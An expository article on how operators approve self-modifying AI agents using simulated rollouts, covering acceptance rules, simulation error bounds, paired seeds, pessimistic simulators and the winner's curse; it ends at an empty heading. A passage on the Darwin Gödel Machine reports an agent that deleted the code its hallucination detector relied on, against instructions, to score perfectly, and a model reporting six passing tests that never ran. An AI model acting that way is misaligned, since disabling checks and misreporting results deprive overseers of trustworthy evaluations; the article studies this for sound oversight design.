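# Validating an agent's changes to itself in simulated rollouts

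## What it means to approve an agent's change to itself in simulation

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks in several steps by calling tools, looking up records and editing files. Some agents also change themselves. After a run of failures, such an agent may rewrite its instructions, patch its own code or add a tool. A lasting change of this kind, which applies to all later work, is called a self-modification. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems, so someone has to decide which proposed changes take effect. Operators often decide by running the changed agent on test tasks in a simulated setting, comparing its score with the old version's, and adopting the change if the comparison is favorable.

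### The approval loop

For example, a customer-service agent might rewrite its own rules for refunds. The incumbent is the version now in use. Its logs show a cluster of failures, such as customers with a clear case for a refund who gave up waiting for a human to approve it. The agent drafts a new rule from those logs. The candidate is the version that would result from adopting the draft, and at this stage nothing has changed for any customer.

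The operator now runs the candidate in a simulator, a stand-in for the real setting. For refunds, this could be a dummy order database and a second language model that plays customers. The candidate and the incumbent each work through the same few hundred requests, and each complete run on one request is a rollout. An acceptance rule that the operator fixed beforehand then compares their scores. A candidate that passes becomes the new incumbent, which the next proposal has to beat. If it fails, the operator discards it and the old refund rule stays in force.

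The simplest acceptance rule takes whichever version has the higher average, but others are stricter. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) analyses a rule with two thresholds on a fixed suite of tests. One part of the suite must improve by at least a set amount, and the average change on the rest must stay below a set limit. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) treats the process as admission control, in which the agent may propose any update to its behaviour but an external runtime controls which updates persist. The runtime replays the failure that prompted the update. It also replays protected cases, which are tasks the current version already handles well, to check whether the update breaks them.

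An agent can change two parts of itself, which Ren and colleagues describe as the numerical weights of its language model and the scaffold around the model, meaning its instructions, memory, tools and control logic. What an agent picks up within a single conversation belongs to neither, since it normally disappears when the task ends. Changes to the scaffold are quicker to make and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, which also cost more and alter behaviour broadly. This difference affects how much testing a change needs. An operator can read a new refund rule in a minute and withdraw it just as fast, whereas retraining on refund conversations may also alter how the agent answers questions about delivery, which nobody thought to test.

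### Why the test runs in a simulator

Testing each candidate on real customers instead would be slow and risky. The operator would need several hundred live requests per version to distinguish a 70% success rate from a 76% one with any confidence, and an agent that drafts changes all day produces candidates much faster than customers produce refund requests. Meanwhile, an agent following a bad rule would pay out real money by mistake or turn away people with valid claims. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from the same problem in *When Better Gets Worse*, noting that evaluation in deployment is often too costly to apply to every candidate.

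A simulator also allows comparisons that are impossible in real use. An operator can test both versions on the same impatient customer with the same lost parcel. The advantages are larger in programming, because a test suite either passes or fails within minutes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that feedback in software environments is dense, reproducible and inexpensive, and that most work on self-evolving coding agents stays inside such environments. The survey cautions that simulation is an incomplete proxy for physical deployment, where sensors and hardware affect the outcome, and suggests starting in simulation and then running controlled physical trials.

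### Simulated gain and deployed gain

Two differences need to be kept apart. Let S be a version's average score in the simulator, and D its average score in real use. Then:

- simulated gain: Δsim = S(candidate) − S(incumbent)
- deployed gain: Δdep = D(candidate) − D(incumbent)

The operator observes Δsim and wants to know Δdep. In the refund case, the incumbent resolves 70% of real requests and the candidate would resolve 76%, so Δdep is 6 percentage points, but the operator can't see either rate when making the decision. Suppose the simulator gives 81% for the incumbent and 90% for the candidate, which are 11 and 14 points too high. Δsim is then 9 points, which overstates the gain but correctly shows that the candidate is better.

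Wang and colleagues define deployed improvement, Δdep, so that each version is measured under the conditions it creates. Once the new refund rule is live, customers may learn that small claims go through without questions, and more of them may file small claims. The candidate then faces a different mix of requests from the one the incumbent faced. The candidate's 76% includes the effect of this deployment response, but a simulator whose customers never learn leaves it out. If the response is strong enough, or the simulator errs badly in some other way, the result can be a reversal, in which a change has a positive simulated gain and a negative deployed gain.

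### From proof to benchmark scores

The best-known early answer to the approval problem used proofs instead of trial runs. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code if it first proves the rewrite useful. One part of the program deals with the environment, while another searches through pairs of rewriting code and attempted proofs. The program runs a rewrite only after proving that running it now yields higher utility than leaving the program as it is. Utility typically means the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, taking into account the resources used by computation. The rewrite may also replace the proof searcher. Since leaving the program as it is includes continuing the search, a rewrite that meets the condition is also better than waiting for a later one.

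Such a proof starts from axioms about the machine's hardware, initial code, rewards and environment. The environmental axioms can be weak, stating only that the environment belongs to some very large family of possibilities, or strong, stating exactly how it will behave. Strong axioms make more theorems provable but leave more room for error. The Gödel machine therefore also judges its changes in a model of the world. If its axioms misdescribe how customers behave, a valid proof about refunds may not hold for real customers. Schmidhuber also observes that the proof only has to establish which option has the higher utility, not the true utility of either, and this carries over to simulators. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the effort without knowing the machine's total lifetime utility.

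The guarantee requires the machine to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness results show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, and a real machine also has limited time and memory. An agent built on a language model would get stuck much earlier, because the effect of a new refund rule depends on how the model reads the wording and what customers do next, and nobody has axioms that describe either.

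Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore dropped the proof and relied on test results. A statistical bound on the risk of accepting a harmful change lies between the two. Their system begins with a single coding agent, a language model with frozen weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, software picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement. The parent then implements the proposal in its own code, and the resulting child is tested on a benchmark. On SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects, each child first attempts 10 tasks. Children that can still edit code attempt 50 more, and those that solve over 40% of the first 60 and rank among the top two attempt another 140.

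Unlike the approval loop in the refund case, the archive accepts any child that runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't beat its parent. Scores matter later, when the system draws the next parent. Each version's weight in that draw is the product of two factors. The first rises steeply with its benchmark score around a midpoint of 50%, and the second is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of working children it already has. A childless version that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%, but once the higher-scoring version has nine working children, the two are about equally likely. Every version with an imperfect score keeps a weight above zero.

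Keeping poor versions helped. The lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench included two dips in score. The full system reached 50.0%, compared with 39.7% for a variant that always built on the current best version and 23.0% for one that kept only the latest working version. However, an operator with one agent in service cannot copy the method directly, because a weak version at the refund desk would deal with customers instead of sitting harmlessly in an archive.

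The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models behind these figures are several generations old, so the results are now of historical interest. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, so approving changes in simulation is expensive, though less so than the alternatives.

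The evidence that the gains carry over to other benchmarks and models is mixed. The agent that the system evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's result, although it had never seen that benchmark. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, against 19.0% for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, barely improved on the starting agent when run with other models, scoring 33.3% against 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.8% against 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues interpret these results too as a sign that the improvements generalise, which seems generous for gains of little more than a percentage point. They measured every gain in simulation and did not deploy any of the agents in real development work, so the gains in deployment remain unknown.

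The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the hand-written procedure that turned failure logs into proposals, nor the way it chose parents and scored children. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the proposal procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that modifies agents, and it can rewrite both. They wanted self-improvement to work outside programming. An agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing its own code, but getting better at a task like reviewing papers doesn't necessarily improve that ability.

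In one test, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The hyperagents' median accuracy over five runs rose from 0.0 to 0.710, but part of that rise came from learning the answer format, since the initial answers were in the wrong one. The original system had a median of 0.0. A version that the researchers adapted by hand to the new domains reached 0.590, which was not significantly different from the hyperagents' result. A transfer test gives clearer evidence for the editable procedure. The researchers took modification procedures that had evolved on paper review and robotics, held them fixed, and used them to produce graders for olympiad mathematics. Starting from an agent that scored zero, these procedures produced graders with a median gain of 0.620 within 50 rounds, while the original procedure had a median gain of zero. In the main experiments, the researchers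 kept parent selection and evaluation fixed, partly for stability and safety, so the agent could change how it looked for improvements but not how they were evaluated.

### Two senses of "certify"

Once scores replace proofs, saying that a simulator "can certify" a change is ambiguous. It can mean that the verdict is justified despite the simulator's errors. In the refund example, the simulator scored both versions too high. Suppose this is because simulated customers are unusually cooperative and give their order number at once. If the operator has evidence that this helps both versions about equally, they have good grounds to accept the candidate, even though neither version will reach its simulated score (81% or 90%) in practice.

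Approval may also mean only that the simulator is able to return a pass. Suppose the simulator counts a request as resolved whenever money reaches the customer. Any looser rule then scores higher, including one that pays out on fraudulent claims. The refund candidate passes, and the pass happens to be correct, because the real resolution rate rises from 70% to 76%. The operator still had no grounds for approving it, since the same simulator would have passed a looser rule that lowered the rate to 60%. A verdict can be true without the test supporting it, so a record of changes that worked out well is evidence for the test only if the test would have stopped some that did not.

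The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments include an unsupported pass. Zhang and colleagues ran their system on a different problem. With a very long context, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling any tool, and in one case it reported six passing tests that had never run. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code label every real tool call with special markers, then searched the model's own text for imitations of them. One variant actually reduced the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored the full 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, against its instructions. The detector therefore found nothing, although the model was still inventing tool calls as before.

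## When a simulator that is wrong can still give the right verdict

An approval compares two versions, so the simulator's error on either one matters less than the difference between the two errors. Let e be the amount by which the simulator overstates a version's real score, so that e = S − D. Subtracting the deployed gain from the simulated gain leaves:

- Δsim − Δdep = e(candidate) − e(incumbent)

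Any error that the two versions share cancels out. The verdict is right as long as the remainder is smaller than the deployed gain.

Suppose a refund simulator scores the incumbent at 85% and the candidate at 90%, when the real rates are 70% and 76%. Its scores are 15 and 14 points too high, but the simulated gain of 5 points is close to the deployed gain of 6, so the candidate rightly passes. A simulator with much smaller errors can lead to the wrong verdict if those errors are in opposite directions. If it scored the incumbent at 74%, 4 points too high, and the candidate at 73%, 3 points too low, the operator would reject a good change.

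Errors can cancel like this when a change affects only some of the work. Suppose the new rule applies to small claims that used to wait for a human's approval, which make up a tenth of all requests. The figures could then break down as follows, with rounding:

| Requests | Share | Incumbent, real | Incumbent, simulated | Candidate, real | Candidate, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims under the new rule | 10% | 20% | 35% | 80% | 85% |
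| All other requests | 90% | 75.6% | 90.6% | 75.6% | 90.6% |
| Total | 100% | 70% | 85% | 76% | 90% |

Both versions behave identically on nine-tenths of the requests, so the simulator's 15-point error there cancels out when the two are compared, as an error of any size would. The small claims make up the other tenth. There, the simulator's errors for the two versions differ by 10 points, which shifts the overall comparison by 1 point.

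### Improvement Fidelity

Wang and colleagues call this requirement Improvement Fidelity. A test has it to the extent that simulated gains preserve the sign and ordering of deployed gains over the changes that the agent's improvement process proposes. Formally, they average a loss comparing Δsim with Δdep over the distribution of those changes. With absolute error as the loss, this is the average error in the gain. They also measure how often the two gains have the same sign, excluding ties, and the reversal rate, which is the share of changes with a positive simulated gain that are reversals.

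The choice of distribution matters in practice. An operator might find that a simulator ranks a varied collection of old agents well, but the agent proposes small edits to its current refund rules, and the simulator could perform quite differently on those edits.

Proposition 1 in their paper gives a sufficient condition. Suppose every version's simulated score is within ε of its real score. The errors for any two versions can then differ by at most 2ε, when one is +ε and the other −ε, so the simulated gain is within 2ε of the deployed gain. The simulated gain therefore has the right sign whenever the deployed gain exceeds 2ε in size. The operator doesn't know the deployed gain, but the same bound implies that it is positive whenever the simulated gain is above 2ε.

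This bound guarantees nothing in the refund example, because the simulator is 15 points out on the incumbent, so ε is at least 15 and 2ε is at least 30 points, far above a gain of 5 or 6. The verdict is still right because the two errors are in the same direction, while the bound allows for errors in opposite directions. Evidence about the direction of the errors therefore helps a great deal. If the operator could show that the simulator overstates every version by 12 to 16 points, the errors could differ by at most 4 points, and a simulated gain of 5 would be enough to show that the change is an improvement. Evidence about which requests the change affects also helps. If the new rule can only affect a tenth of requests, and the simulator is within 15 points on those, the worst-case error in the overall gain falls from 30 points to 3.

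Proposition 2 shows that a simulator can be accurate on average and still give the wrong verdict on every change an agent proposes. Suppose ten versions of an agent have real scores spaced evenly from 0 to 1, one-ninth apart. The simulator scores eight of them perfectly and swaps the scores of two neighbours. Each swapped score is off by one-ninth, so the mean error over all ten is 2/90, or about 0.022, and the rank correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.988. If the agent always proposes to replace the better of the two swapped versions with the worse one, every proposal has a simulated gain of 0.11 and a deployed gain of −0.11, so the reversal rate is 1. As the number of versions grows, the mean error and the ranking error shrink towards zero, but the reversal rate stays at 1.

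The construction shows that a simulator's good average record does not guarantee that its verdict on a particular change is right, though operators may be tempted to assume it does. The construction is deliberately extreme, however. Few agents would propose exactly the one change that the simulator misjudges, and the loss from each wrong verdict shrinks as the versions move closer together.

Proposition 4 covers a choice among several candidates and the incumbent, whose gain is zero by definition. Let ε now bound the error in each candidate's gain, and suppose the operator picks the option with the highest simulated gain. The best option's real gain is at most ε above its simulated gain. That simulated gain is no higher than the chosen option's, which is at most ε above the chosen option's real gain. The chosen option's real gain is therefore at most 2ε below the best option's. If the best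 option's real gain exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2ε, the operator picks the best option.

For example, suppose candidate A has a deployed gain of 6 points and a simulated gain of 5, while candidate B has a deployed gain of 3 and a simulated gain of 6. The largest error is 3 points. A's real lead over B is 3 points, below the required 6, and the operator picks B. B's deployed gain is 3 points lower than A's, but B still improves on the incumbent. If A is the only candidate, the error in the gain is 1 point and the lead over the incumbent is 6, so Proposition 4 supports the verdict that Proposition 1 could not. The propositions differ only in that Proposition 4 starts from errors in gains and Proposition 1 starts from errors in levels.

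### How small errors add up over a rollout

To find a value for ε, an operator might measure how often the simulator gets a single step wrong, then work out the effect on a whole rollout. The simulation lemma is a standard result for this purpose in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. The lemma applies to tasks modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and a reward.

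Kearns and Singh proved the original lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They wanted to know how often an agent must visit a state before its statistics are good enough to plan with. They call a model an α-approximation if every transition probability and expected reward is within α of its true value. For a task with N states and T steps, where G is the largest possible return over those steps, they showed that an α on the order of (ε/(N·T·G))² keeps a policy's return in the model within ε of its real return. Halving ε therefore means cutting α to a quarter.

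Later versions state the error per step as a whole. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the resulting bound grows with the square of the effective number of steps, and gives this as the reason some researchers run learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) showed that the usual proof overstates the possible error because it adds more misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%.

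They instead track how much the simulated and real distributions still overlap. Let δ be the share of probability that the simulator misplaces at each step. If the simulator and reality run side by side, with each next step drawn so that the two agree as often as their probabilities allow, they agree on one step with probability at least 1 − δ, and on all H steps of a rollout with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. When they agree on every step, the request succeeds in both or fails in both, so the two success rates can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^H. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) likewise bounds the difference in value by the distance between whole trajectories, which suits a task with a single verdict at the end.

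With an error of 1% per step, this bound allows a difference of 9.6 percentage points over 10 steps and 39.5 over 50. A score that accumulates step by step is less affected, because the early steps are still mostly right. If each of the 50 steps earns up to one point, Lobel and Parr's finite-horizon formula allows an error of 10.5 points out of 50, or 21%.

Proposition 1 can guarantee the right verdict on a 6-point gain only if each version's score is accurate to within 3 points. Over 50 steps, the simulator would have to misplace fewer than about 0.06% of steps. A language model playing customers is unlikely to come close to this.

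No one can tighten the bound without knowing more about the errors. Lobel and Parr prove this with a two-state world in which the real agent stays in the good state forever, while the simulated agent has a small probability of slipping into the bad one at each step. In the refund case, simulated customers might have a 1% chance of abandoning the conversation on each turn, though real customers never do. If both versions need 50 turns, real success rates of 70% for the incumbent and 76% for the candidate become about 42% and 46% in simulation. Both scores are far too low, but the candidate still wins. If the incumbent needs only 10 turns and the candidate 50, the scores become 63% and 46%, and the better agent loses because it is exposed to the same 1% error over five times as many turns.

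The version of the lemma in *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) requires the simulator to be accurate only for the policy under evaluation. To approve a change, an operator therefore needs accuracy only in the situations that the two versions actually reach. A second lemma, in the model-based survey, splits the error into the model's bias and the distance between the evaluated policy and the policy that collected the data. An operator who builds a simulator from the incumbent's logs should expect it to be more accurate for the incumbent than for a candidate that behaves differently, so the errors for the two versions will not cancel.

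Worst-case bounds on absolute accuracy will therefore rarely justify a pass for an agent that takes many steps. An operator can instead base the case for a pass on errors that both versions share, a simulator known to underrate the candidate, or a property that does not depend on simulated behaviour.

### Matched runs and shared errors

Running both versions of the agent in the same simulated world can deal with both chance and systematic error, but matching the worlds is enough by itself only for chance.

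Chance enters through random numbers. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and the same seed reproduces the same draws. If both versions receive the same request from the same simulated customer with the same seed, neither has better luck than the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, sets out the effect for n seeds:

- variance of the paired difference = variance with independent seeds − (2/n) × covariance of the two scores

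Pairing makes the estimate more precise when the two scores rise and fall together across seeds, because their covariance is then positive. It does not change the precision when the covariance is zero, and it makes the estimate less precise when the covariance is negative.

Suppose the operator runs both refund versions on 200 matched requests. Both resolve 168, the candidate alone resolves 12, the incumbent alone resolves 2, and neither resolves 18. The scores are again 90% and 85%. An analysis that treats the runs as independent gives a gain of 5 points with a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 points, which is compatible with no gain. The paired analysis gives the same gain with a margin of about 3.6 points. The operator would need about 640 requests for each version to get that margin from independent runs.

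Sharma measured the effect in a simulated economy of 100 households, comparing government policies with and without a basic income on 22 shared seeds. The correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the simulated government aimed at both output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by an estimated 0.039. The paired interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027. The independent interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, so with the same number of runs (44), only the paired analysis could show that inequality fell.

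Matching random numbers helps less when the change acts more directly on the outcome. In the health simulations of *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), it cut the number of runs needed 38-fold in one comparison and 3-fold in another. The correlation between matched runs was weaker for maternal deaths, which the simulated treatment prevents directly, than for births. Pairing the refund versions will likewise help least on the small claims the new rule covers.

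A shared seed is also not enough if the two runs draw their random numbers in a different order. If each run uses a single stream and the candidate asks one fewer question, the number that sets the delivery date in one run may set the customer's patience in the other. Operators can avoid this by giving each source of randomness its own stream.

Language models add their own randomness because they draw each word or part of a word from a probability distribution. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had different models make these draws with the same random noise. On several benchmarks, they needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions as with independent noise. They expect the largest savings between similar models, such as two fine-tuned versions of one original. An incumbent and a candidate that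 differ by one refund rule are even more similar. The method requires control over how both models sample. The researchers also showed that shared noise can change the ranking of three or more models when a judge compares their answers side by side.

The operator can check whether pairing helped by using the variances and correlation from the paired runs, because sharing random numbers doesn't change either version's own distribution of scores. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), a study of factory, call-centre and warehouse simulations, repeats a textbook warning that the only way to find out is to run the simulations again without shared random numbers, but that seems too strict here.

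Matching cannot remove a systematic error. If every simulated customer is too cooperative, 10,000 matched runs will precisely measure the gain among cooperative customers, which may differ from the gain among real ones. The operator needs a separate argument that the flaw affects both versions alike.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, offer a way to test this by comparing the new policy with the old one in every model that could be true. For the refund agent, the operator could build three simulators whose customers differ in how cooperative they are. Suppose the incumbent scores 85%, 74% and 62% in them, and the candidate 90%, 80% and 66%. A cautious rule that compares the candidate's worst score with the incumbent's best would reject the candidate, since 66 is below 85. It would also reject an exact copy of the incumbent,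 since 62 is below 85. Petrik and colleagues instead recommend comparing the two policies within each simulator and taking the smallest lead. The candidate leads by 5, 6 and 4 points, so its smallest lead is still positive. They argue that errors in a model often affect both policies similarly and so have little effect on the difference.

The argument assumes that reality lies within the set of models. Three simulators are only a sample of that set, and Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the worst case over all of it is computationally intractable in general. The argument also fails where the candidate enters situations that the incumbent avoids. For example, in a simulator with no dishonest customers, a candidate that pays small claims without questions will do well, while the missing fraud will hardly affect the score of an incumbent that sends those claims to a human.

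To check whether the simulator's errors cancel, the operator can find where the two versions first act differently in each matched pair of runs, then compare the simulator's next response with real records of similar situations. If the incumbent never paid without asking, the logs contain no such records, and the operator has no grounds for assuming that the errors cancel.

### A pessimistic simulator and a real record

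The incumbent already has a record in real use, so the operator does not have to simulate it. If the simulator is certain not to overstate the candidate's real score, and the simulated score still exceeds the incumbent's real score, then the candidate is better. This holds however much the simulator understates the candidate's score.

Kearns and Singh built a simple model of this kind. They divided states into known ones, which had enough data, and unknown ones, which did not, and made every move to an unknown state lead to a dead end with no reward. Since real rewards in their setting are never negative, no policy can get more reward in this model than in reality, apart from the small error in estimating the known states. In the refund simulator, the operator would count a run as a failure as soon as it entered a situation that the logs don't cover. *MOReL* (2020), a method for learning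 from fixed datasets, uses the same kind of pessimism to keep an agent from entering states it cannot predict.

Suppose the candidate resolves 90% of simulated requests, but 16 points of that come from runs that pass through unfamiliar situations. Counting those runs as failures leaves 74%, and subtracting another point for errors in familiar situations leaves 73%. The incumbent resolved 70% of its last 5,000 real requests. Both figures are estimates, so the operator should compare the low end of the candidate's range with the high end of the incumbent's. With 4,000 simulated runs, these are about 71.6% and 71.3%, so the candidate narrowly passes.

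This argument depends on the incumbent's real record. Suppose the operator also ran the incumbent through the pessimistic simulator and it scored 60%. A second candidate that scored 62% would look like an improvement, but the operator would know only that it resolves at least 62% of real requests, while the incumbent is known to resolve 70%.

The same three researchers worked out a graded version a year earlier in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). Their method uses an error function that gives, for every state and action, an upper limit on how far the simulator's probabilities are from the true ones. At each step, it subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to that limit. A policy's score in the penalised simulator is then a lower bound on its real performance, and the method adopts the new policy only if this score beats the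 old policy's known performance.

The guarantee can be too cautious to use. The penalty is set as if any simulator error could lose the agent all the reward it might still earn. With rewards of up to 1 per step and an effective length of 50 steps, a simulator that misplaces 1% of the probability incurs a penalty of 0.98 per step, which cancels almost the whole reward. Chow and colleagues therefore propose a second method, which searches for the worst transition probabilities that the error function permits. It approves every policy that passes with the penalty, and sometimes others, but takes more computation. Some caution is unavoidable, though, since *MOReL* reports that no method working from a fixed dataset can improve on the paper's bound in the worst case.

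The argument holds only if the model's true error stays within the claimed limits. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that MOPO, a widely used method of this type, simply assumes that its uncertainty estimate bounds the model's error. Statistics can provide such a bound for a state with many recorded visits. But when a language model plays an angry customer, nobody has the true probabilities to compare it with. The model-based survey also acknowledges that the largest error over all states and actions is hard to assess in practice.

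An operator can try to refute the claim that the simulator is pessimistic by using it to test earlier versions of the refund agent, whose real success rates are known. If any version scores above its real rate by more than chance would explain, the simulator is not pessimistic. If none does, that is weaker evidence in favor of the claim, especially if those versions all resembled the incumbent.

How customers respond to deployment needs separate treatment, because logs from the incumbent's time in service only reflect customers who have learned to deal with the incumbent. Wang and colleagues found in simulated poker that many more apparent improvements turned into losses when opponents had longer to adapt. A pessimistic refund simulator would therefore have to include customers who have discovered the new rule and exploit it, at a rate the operator has reason to believe is an upper limit.

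### Properties that hold whatever the customers do

Some properties of a candidate do not depend on how customers behave. Suppose the payment tool refuses any refund that would take the day's total above $5,000. The total starts at zero, so it can never exceed the limit, whatever payments the agent requests, in whatever order, and whatever customers say. This argument does not rely on the simulator, so errors in the simulator cannot invalidate it.

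Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, generalises this idea as over-approximation. The analyst builds a simpler model that permits everything the real system can do, and usually more, rather than one that imitates the system closely. *Probabilistic Program Abstractions* (2017) defines a sound over-approximation as one whose possible outputs include the real program's output for every input. So if none of the model's possible outputs is bad, none of the program's can be.

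*Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025) applies the idea to the search for counterexamples, meaning states from which a property fails. In one example, which models cars at a traffic light, the property is that no car is ever driving while the light is red. A sound analysis may report counterexamples that do not exist in the real system but cannot miss one that does, so finding none proves the property. A false alarm wastes the analyst's time and usually means the model is too coarse.

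A test simulator shows only some of the behaviour real customers could produce. If 10,000 simulated runs contain no overpayment, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that overpayments occur in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 runs with simulated customers. The runs set no limit on the overpayment rate for customers unlike the simulated ones.

Over-approximation supports only certain kinds of claim. *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement* (2017) draws on a proof that properties of all possible runs carry over from the simplified system to the real one. "The agent never pays out more than $5,000 a day" is such a property. *When are Stochastic Transition Systems Tameable?* (2017) gives conditions under which a system with random behaviour inherits properties that hold with probability one, for example that every request eventually reaches a final decision.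 A success rate of 76% is neither kind of property, and over-approximation can't establish it, because a model that permits every conceivable customer also permits a day on which all of them hang up.

The proof also covers only what the model represents. *Formalizing Cyber–Physical System Model Transformation via Abstract Interpretation* (2019) points out that nobody can derive a property from a model that does not capture it. If the agent can also issue vouchers, and the model contains only refunds, the $5,000 limit does not restrict spending on vouchers. The real tool must also conform to the model, meaning that it does nothing the model rules out. Suppose the day's total is $4,900 and two requests for $100 arrive at once. If the tool checks both against the old total before updating it, both go through and the total reaches $5,100.

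These assumptions are easier to check than anything about customer behaviour, because they concern code the operator controls. An engineer can list every account and program that can move money and confirm that each goes through the tool. Testers can bypass the agent and send the tool requests for huge or negative amounts, and hundreds of requests at once. Once the agent is in use, a separate program can add up the day's payments from the bank's records and raise an alarm if the total passes the limit. With a self-modifying agent, the operator must also confirm that no candidate can edit the tool or obtain its credentials, since the proof applies only to the code the analyst examined.

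A limit of this kind caps the daily payout if the operator approves the wrong change. It does not show that the candidate is an improvement, since an agent that refused every refund would also comply with it. A bad rule can still harm customers with valid claims, so the evidence for adopting the candidate has to come from matched runs with shared errors or from a pessimistic comparison with the incumbent's record.

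## How a simulator comes to pass a change that fails in use

Matched runs are a reliable comparison only while the simulator's errors affect both versions equally. Searching through many possible changes tends to make the errors unequal, because the drafts that score best are disproportionately those whose simulated scores are too high. The errors also differ between versions when customers respond to the new version, when a change acts through something the simulator leaves out, and when a candidate satisfies the scorer without doing the work. Each of these failures leaves a different pattern in the data, which can help an operator find the cause of a doubtful pass.

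### Choosing the best of many candidates

Suppose the agent drafts 20 refund rules that all work exactly as well as the current one. The operator measures each draft's gain in the simulator with a standard error of 3 percentage points, so results typically land a few points above or below zero by chance. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring draft appears to gain about 1.87 × 3 = 5.6 points. That is almost as much as the gain from a draft that really raises the resolution rate from 70% to 76%.

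Each of the 20 estimates is unbiased, and the bias comes only from picking the highest. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a general formula for the average overstatement:

- overstatement of the best candidate = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread of the measured gains across candidates, h² is the share of the variance in those gains that comes from real differences, and κ depends on the number of candidates (1.03 for 4, 1.87 for 20). When there are no real differences between candidates, h² is zero and the formula gives 5.6 points.

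When the drafts do differ, picking the one that scores highest does some good. If their true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, σ rises to about 3.6 and h² is 0.31. The top-scoring draft measures 6.7 points above the average draft but is really 2.1 points above it. If the average draft is neutral, adopting the top-scoring one is right, although the real gain is less than a third of the measured gain. If the average draft lowers the resolution rate by 3 points, measurement noise alone makes the top-scoring one appear to gain 3.7 points when it really loses 0.9.

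Most drafts may well be harmful. Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. Of the later ones, only 4% to 39% improved on the version they would replace, depending on the setting, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. In another experiment, a newer model started from a competent instruction and tested its rewrites on 16 items. Accuracy on those items rose by 12.5 points for sorting questions by type and 14.1 for sorting bank customers' messages, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0. With 256 test items, the gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points on the test items and 4.3 and 1.8 on the held-out items. These averages come from only four runs each, but in the larger pre-registered study in the same paper, loops with few test items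 also produced final scores far above their true accuracy.

The figure of 5.6 assumes that the 20 errors are independent, but drafts that face the same requests and the same incumbent share part of their error. If the incumbent does badly on those requests, every draft looks better by the same amount, so none gains an advantage over the others. In Hu and Tang's runs, error that the candidates did not share made up 44% to 60% of the error variance. At those rates, the best of 20 equal drafts would appear to gain about 3.7 to 4.3 points. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, likewise found that, for a fixed number of test items, scoring all candidates on the same items overstates the winner's score much less than giving each candidate its own. They also showed that for 20 independent errors with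 a standard deviation of 3 points, the average overstatement cannot exceed about 9.2 points, even if the errors are not normally distributed.

This failure shows up as a gain that shrinks on fresh requests from the same simulator. To check for it, the operator can rerun the winning draft and the incumbent on requests that weren't used to pick the winner. Hu and Tang did this with 64 unused items, which removed the average bias and cut the typical error in a loop's reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as the refund candidate's whole gain, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

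### Searching inside a flawed model

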